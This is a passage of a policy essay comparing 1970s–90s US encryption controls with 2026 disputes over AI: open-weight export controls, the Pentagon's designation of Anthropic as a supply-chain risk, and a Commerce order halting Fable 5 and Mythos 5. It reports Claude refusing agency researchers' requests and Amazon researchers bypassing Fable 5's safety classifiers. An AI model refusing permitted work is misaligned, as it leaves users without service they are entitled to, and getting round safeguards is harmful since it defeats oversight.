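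### Why the NSA objected

The NSA reads other countries' messages and protects those of the US government. Until the 1970s, few others worked in cryptography. The most advanced techniques were secret and the commercial market was small, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the idea of public-key cryptography. With older codes, both sides had to share a secret key beforehand. In public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps private a second key that unlocks it. Strangers can therefore write to each other in secret. Three researchers at MIT produced a practical version in 1977.

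The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, and that academic papers would show them where their existing codes were weak. Its director, Bobby Inman, warned publicly in 1979 that unrestrained publication could damage the agency's work. The FBI later worried about criminals whose calls it could no longer understand.

Congress had given the NSA no direct power over private cryptographers, so the agency relied on arms export law and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The State Department's Munitions List of goods that required an export licence included encryption devices, and later software, alongside tanks and missiles. The list also covered technical information, and explaining it to a foreigner inside the United States could count as an export. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might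 break this law. But in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas about cryptography would be unconstitutional.

### The secrecy orders of 1978

Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a defence agency that thinks publishing an invention would harm national security can have the Patent Office withhold the patent and order the inventor not to discuss it. Unlike restricted data about nuclear weapons, which is secret from its creation, the invention becomes secret only when the inventor receives the order.

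George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device in April 1978. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that the order threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or time limit for the secrecy and did not mention that he could appeal, although the Act allowed it.

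That month Carl Nicolai and three partners received an order covering their Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for radios and telephones that cost about $100. They had applied for a patent in October 1977, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*. Time reported that the NSA had first offered the inventors research contracts and then consulting work, which they declined.

The NSA was divided over the scrambler. Schneier (2021), in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, quotes an internal history in which two NSA directorates saw no need for secrecy. One official said it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The directorate that collected foreign intelligence still wanted a secrecy order.

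After protests in the press, the government lifted Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Inman then sought a voluntary arrangement. From 1981, cryptographers could send their papers to the NSA before publication and were free to ignore its comments.

### A spare key and a free program

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls with a secret algorithm designed by the NSA, and the government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves. Nobody had to buy the chip, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make it the standard.

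Each Clipper chip sent a block of data with the call so that police could find the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge this block and keep the encryption without giving police access to the key. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a telephone when the US government held a copy of its key, and the scheme ended within a few years.

In June 1991, Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a home computer strong encryption for email. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. In 1993 the Customs Service began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or explaining why.

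The export rules treated paper and disks differently. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a textbook that contained encryption programs but classed a floppy disk with the same programs as a munition. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Two years later volunteers in Norway scanned the printed source code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

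### Bernstein's lawsuit and the retreat

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he needed a licence. Publishing without one risked severe civil and criminal penalties, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's page *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. The foundation, a civil liberties group, supported his case. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that the rule violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and a federal judge agreed in 1996.

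At the end of 1996, President Clinton transferred control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies still needed licences to export strong encryption, and the Justice Department now helped to review their applications, although the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) looked like a move from treating encryption as a security matter to regulating it as a product. For two years, companies could export somewhat stronger products than before if they promised to develop systems with spare keys.

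Bernstein amended his complaint to cover the new rules. In May 1999 the federal Court of Appeals in San Francisco held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, and that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained it before publication. The dissenting judge in the 2–1 decision thought the code was mainly a tool for controlling computers. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) warned that it was "a huge 'if'" whether the ruling would last. On 30 September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

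The government changed the rules before the rehearing. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export any encryption product to private customers, and retail products to foreign governments, except in countries under American embargo. Foreign employees of American computer companies no longer needed a licence to work on encryption in the United States, according to the bureau's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). In April 2000 another appeals court, in Ohio, also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left the government some room to regulate what code does. Bernstein's suit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the old rules.

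### Why the controls failed

Copying PGP cost nothing, so officials could not recall it once it was abroad. But the controls did affect the products of large companies, which obeyed the law. Netscape gave Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1995 a French student broke a message with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 computers. For most of the 1990s, then, the NSA kept strong encryption out of the software that most foreigners used.

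Export controls cost American companies sales, because foreign competitors outside the Commerce Department's control also sold encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. Banks and online shops also needed encryption to do business. IBM, Microsoft, Sun Microsystems and Citigroup all sent the department comments on its new export rule.

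The government was also divided. A National Academies committee that Congress had asked for advice recommended in 1996 relaxing the export controls and imposing no limits on encryption within the United States. By 1999 more than half the House was sponsoring a bill to loosen the export controls, while the FBI wanted spare decryption keys for domestic products too.

Commercial demand was probably the main reason the export rules changed. Bernstein never won a lasting victory in court, and PGP had been abroad for more than eight years when the rules changed. But Bernstein's lawsuit did give the administration a reason to change them before it risked a worse defeat.

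### What the state kept, and who had leverage

Officials still reviewed many products before export, and a company needed a licence to sell specialised equipment to a foreign government. In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped that licence requirement for the European Union and eight other countries. The Invention Secrecy Act also remained in force. The Federation of American Scientists reported 5,520 secrecy orders in force in September 2014, most of them years old. The NSA meanwhile found ways around encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme that cost about $250 million a year and whose work included covertly weakening commercial security products.

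The US government had tried to control inventions, exports and technical knowledge, but never the use of encryption by Americans at home. The State and Commerce departments issued export licences and the Patent Office issued secrecy orders, and the NSA advised all three. Decisions were slow and officials often gave no reasons, so this was security treatment even though civilian agencies administered it. Companies lost foreign sales and had to maintain two versions of their products, and Zimmermann spent three years under threat of prosecution, but nobody lost ownership of a company.

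A lone inventor had little leverage until newspapers took up his case. The software industry had more, because the economy was coming to depend on its products. The state could also tolerate losing, because strong encryption made spying harder but did not give Netscape or Zimmermann any power to coerce the government.

### Open weights and the limits of an order

Opponents of controls on open AI models often cite this history. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, treats the encryption rules as a cautionary tale. The comparison works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they do this. The largest of these models need far more expensive computers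 than PGP did, but users can rent those computers.

Open-weight models are also plentiful abroad. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as now the default source of open weights worldwide. A Japanese company advertised its model in 2026 as free of the risk of export controls, according to an essay on the legal website Lawfare. American companies want open models because they are cheap, and in December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). But the foreign supply could shrink. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship model after China proposed to ban exports of AI that can attack critical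 infrastructure.

Court protection is less certain for model weights than it was for source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech. One essay in Lawfare argues that they are not, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. Another argues that language models have a clear claim to the fullest protection. The first view fits the Bernstein ruling better, since that court relied on the fact that cryptographers read one another's code, and nobody reads billions of learned numbers that way. For now, existing rules still give open models some protection. American export law exempts software that is already widely available, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted in June 2026. The White House's voluntary testing scheme reportedly did not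 cover open models in August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The strongest models are mostly closed. Their developers keep the weights in a limited number of data centres and sell access over the internet, so a government can shut a model down everywhere by ordering one company to do so, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026. These developers also have their own reasons to keep the weights from spreading, whereas Zimmermann wanted as many people as possible to have PGP.

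The effect of such an order depends on how soon an open model catches up. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It used an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the institute had estimated a lag of about three months.

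The lag is longer for hacking, the ability that worried officials most in 2026. In July Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged the leading open model of June significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models. All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post comparing public and private tests, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, and companies also have models that no outsider has tested.

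So an order against a closed model may delay the spread of its hacking abilities by roughly half a year, as long as someone keeps publishing strong open models. That gives defenders time to fix software, but open models are already dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

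A six-month delay would matter much more if the government feared that one company might overpower the state. It would then care most about the leading system, which is the one it can switch off most easily. Open models would be a weak safeguard if recursive self-improvement had widened the gap between them and the leading system.

AI companies may also have leverage that the cryptographers of 1978 lacked. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to upgrade their encryption immediately, after leading AI companies privately told the government about previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that officials saw no immediate and widespread threat and would not name the companies.

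## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about the terms of a sale, whereas the cryptographers of the 1970s wanted to publish work that the government wanted to keep secret. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow two uses. In the last week of February 2026, officials threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude and then banned Claude as a danger to national security.

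### The contract and the two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, based mostly on undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits and could not see what the military typed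 into Claude.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about those two by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering.

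Amodei opposed autonomous weapons on practical grounds, because he thought Claude was not reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would do little to protect Americans. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

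The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military uses of its AI. On 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. According to the radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the military little. But Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An officer under attack has good reason not to want to make that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank allied with Trump, also objects to suppliers of essential AI reserving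 control over lawful military uses.

Parnell's assurance was weaker on weapons than on surveillance, because no American law bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the department can rewrite that policy at any time. Anthropic wanted a limit that would still apply if the policy changed, but Hegseth was unwilling to give a contractor one.

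### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

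At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, NASA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped using Claude.

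OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement reflected the same two principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use standard and said the protections were compatible with it, whereas Anthropic wanted them to apply regardless of what the law allowed.

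Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Title I of the Defense Production Act requires a company to accept the government's priority orders and fill them before other orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 of these orders a year, mostly for routine supplies. Wilfully refusing one is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The Act protects the company from damages claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. The original Act also let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

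President Biden had already applied a milder part of the Act to AI. In an October 2023 executive order, he used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An order for more of the Claude that Anthropic already sold would have been an ordinary use of the Act, but Hegseth wanted Claude on different terms. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic has a usage policy for all its customers, so it could have argued that the two limits were regular terms. The government could have replied that the rule is about ordinary commercial terms, and that dropping two clauses from a contract would have required no work from the company.

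The Pentagon would have had a weaker case for demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude. Some of Claude's limits come from its training, which leads it to refuse certain requests. The rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one, which closely resembles making a new product. But Anthropic had already built special models for the government, and the Pentagon could have argued that a less restricted version was another of these. Anthropic would probably also have claimed that the First Amendment protects its choices about what Claude says.

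Even a lawful order might not have produced a good model. The Act excludes employment contracts, so the government could have ordered Anthropic to deliver a model but could not have made its researchers stay and work on it. Hegseth never issued the order, and no court has decided any of these points.

### The two designation laws

Hegseth used two laws at once, and they differ in one important word. The older, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign suppliers would put sabotaged parts into military networks. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before acting, the secretary must consult his procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain this to Congress. He may then exclude the company from systems used for intelligence, command or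 weapons. He can't ban it from other agencies or forbid military contractors to deal with it, so a firm that sells tyres to the army may still use Claude to write its advertisements.

The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or introduce unwanted functions. The agency must normally warn the company and hear its answer before acting, but it can act immediately in an urgent case. Contractors must remove the company's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

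The government had used neither law against American companies that disagreed with the Pentagon. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the section 3252 designation unprecedented. The government more typically applies the label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The first public FASCSA order, in September 2025, named Acronis, a Swiss software company. Ball had complained in March that the government treated China's DeepSeek more gently. By December 2026 the government had restricted DeepSeek too, according to *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (Howard and Lerman, 2026).

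### Two courts and the same facts

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and sued in both on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in Washington refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The United States was then at war with Iran. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military gets AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

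Michael's four-page memorandum was the government's whole written case for the section 3252 designation. He feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector work told the court in written declarations that the company could do neither. Once the Pentagon installs a model, Anthropic can't access it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence against this. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

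On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that an "adversary" under section 3252 is someone who might secretly sabotage a system, and that a supplier does not become one by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had declared that no milder measure would be enough, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. The government admitted that no statute allowed him to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin also found that the company should have had notice and a chance to respond.

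Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The two limits had been in the Pentagon's contracts for two years without causing alarm. By Michael's own account, the risk grew partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act showed that officials did not really fear sabotage, because using the Act would have treated Claude as essential to the country.

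That last inference is slightly hasty, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and depending on it makes its unreliability dangerous. But the Pentagon also kept Claude for six months and continued negotiating for more of it, which would be strange if it suspected its supplier of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that FASCSA requires no bad motive. Anthropic's training of Claude could lead the model to refuse a task that the military needed done. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to a possible military operation.

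Lin had given little weight to either. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals court gave more weight to the secretary's judgment, as courts often do in wartime.

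The majority is right that nobody can yet examine a large model and be sure what its training has put there. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But this is equally true of OpenAI's models. Anthropic differed in that it had refused the Pentagon's terms, so on the majority's reading a company can become a security risk by refusing to sign an agreement. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA, like the older law, requires malicious intent.

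The majority also held that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's public statements and that the lack of warning had made no difference. The judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints. The holding on warning is in some tension with the same court's ruling five weeks earlier in the case of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That ruling required the government to give notice before such a listing unless it could show particular urgency.

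On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). No decision was known by 4 December.

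Anthropic has won against one designation and lost against the other. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the broader bans, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder the military.

### What each side lost

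The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and told other contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the dispute. Anthropic predicted that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

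Those forecasts came from a plaintiff, and Lin suspended most of the bans after four weeks. The government's lawyers pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in April and June. On 19 November the company went public and raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum ever for a new listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report. Ball had expected the Pentagon's threats to make capital more expensive for AI companies. The threats did not stop Anthropic from raising money, although investors knew by then that a court had blocked the worst of them.

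The shares sold for $83 and closed the first day at $97.17. They were falling the next morning when Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the timing.

The military found it hard to stop using Claude. Adevărul relays a report that American forces used it in the January operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Freedom Bunker cites CNBC's report that they also used it in the Iran war, after the talks had failed. The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all work with Anthropic. In November Michael said the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which go beyond the two uses at issue in court.

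Other parts of the government were meanwhile seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Anthropic had leverage because it had something officials badly wanted, and because its commercial business was so much larger than its military one that it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Thompson had predicted that Anthropic would either submit or be destroyed, but by December neither had happened.

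The government controlled its own purchases and, for a few weeks, also tried to control Anthropic's customers. It did not interfere with the model weights or stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public. But its procedure resembled the handling of a security matter more than anything in the biotechnology cases did, because the president and the secretary announced the punishment on social media before their staff wrote the justification.

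### The nearest cases in biotechnology

During the Covid pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to put vaccine makers ahead of other customers for scarce supplies such as filters and chemicals. The companies mostly welcomed this. In October 2001, after the anthrax letters, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut the government's price from $1.77 a pill to 95 cents. In both cases the government wanted more of a product or a lower price, and did not ask the maker to change the product or accept a use the maker thought was wrong.

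Drug companies have refused to let states use their products in executions. In 2016 Pfizer restricted sales of seven drugs to keep prisons from using them in lethal injections, and required government buyers to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care. These terms closely resemble Anthropic's usage policy. States responded by finding other suppliers, passing laws to keep those suppliers' names secret, or changing the method of execution. In 2018 another manufacturer, Alvogen, persuaded a judge to stop Nevada from using its sedative to kill a prisoner. Officials were annoyed, but no state tried to ban Pfizer's other customers from dealing with it. The states had much less at stake than an army at war, because executions are rare and the states had alternatives.

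The military has also fought over whether a biotechnology product was fit for its purposes. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the Pentagon from forcing troops to take the anthrax vaccine, because the FDA had never properly ruled that it worked against inhaled anthrax. The FDA did so in December 2005, and compulsory vaccination later resumed. No civilian agency had the job of deciding whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon, so the Pentagon and Anthropic each claimed the right to decide. A regulator might have settled that question, but it could hardly have settled the dispute over surveillance, because Anthropic's complaint there was with the law.

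## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in the spring of 2026 was about what the military could buy, and the company kept selling Claude to the public. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI. Ten days later, the Commerce Department went further than the Pentagon had and forbade Anthropic to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. By that night, nobody could use either model.

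### Executive Order 14409

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days, until about 1 August, to design the voluntary testing scheme. The director of the NSA would decide which models the scheme covered.

Section 3(c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, protected developers less than it seemed to. It limits only section 3, while section 5 preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department therefore did not breach the order when it used export law, although it did roughly what many readers thought the order had ruled out.

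### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and met no objection. Another unnamed source on Anthropic's side told Freifeld of Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

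On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. An unnamed source told Politico that it had, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026).

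Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday, described a technique that had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. The company's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), disclosed on 30 June that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. But every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote that the bypass allowed the "operability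 of a cyber weapon".

Accounts of the Friday differ too. Officials say that they spent hours trying to get Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. Both accounts could be largely true. Amodei did argue that the bypass was narrow. He may have refused to withdraw a product over a finding he thought trivial, and officials may have told him little about why they disagreed.

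The possible Chinese connection is the least certain part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised the suspicion with the company. If it was well founded, the government's haste is much easier to understand.

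The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets his department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it now needs a licence, without the public comment that an ordinary rule requires. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The government did not publish the June letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June.

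As cryptographers found in the 1970s, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, because the foreigner could take the knowledge home. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreigners under this rule. Lutnick's letter applied the idea to AI models, so it covered a French student in Boston and a French researcher at Anthropic as well as a French customer in Paris.

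An internet connection shows roughly where a user is, but not their citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check citizenship in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it, as News Times (2026) reported. Anthropic therefore cut off all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but kept selling its older models.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to use these provisions for a rule that covers every foreigner in the world.

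It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, while the model weights stay on the provider's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote use of software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked that power.

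Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, still found the government's authority plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that the law treats information as technology if it is necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might qualify. But to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards were inadequate.

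Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers another argument for the government. Someone who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a rival model, a process called distillation, so access might gradually give the technology away. But BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

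No court settled these questions while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the judge little to decide.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised similar questions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, and whether he had followed the public notice process in the law on emerging technology.

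In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, was responsible for evaluating models. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary is fair, the government's testers had more confidence in Fable than the order implied.

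### How access returned

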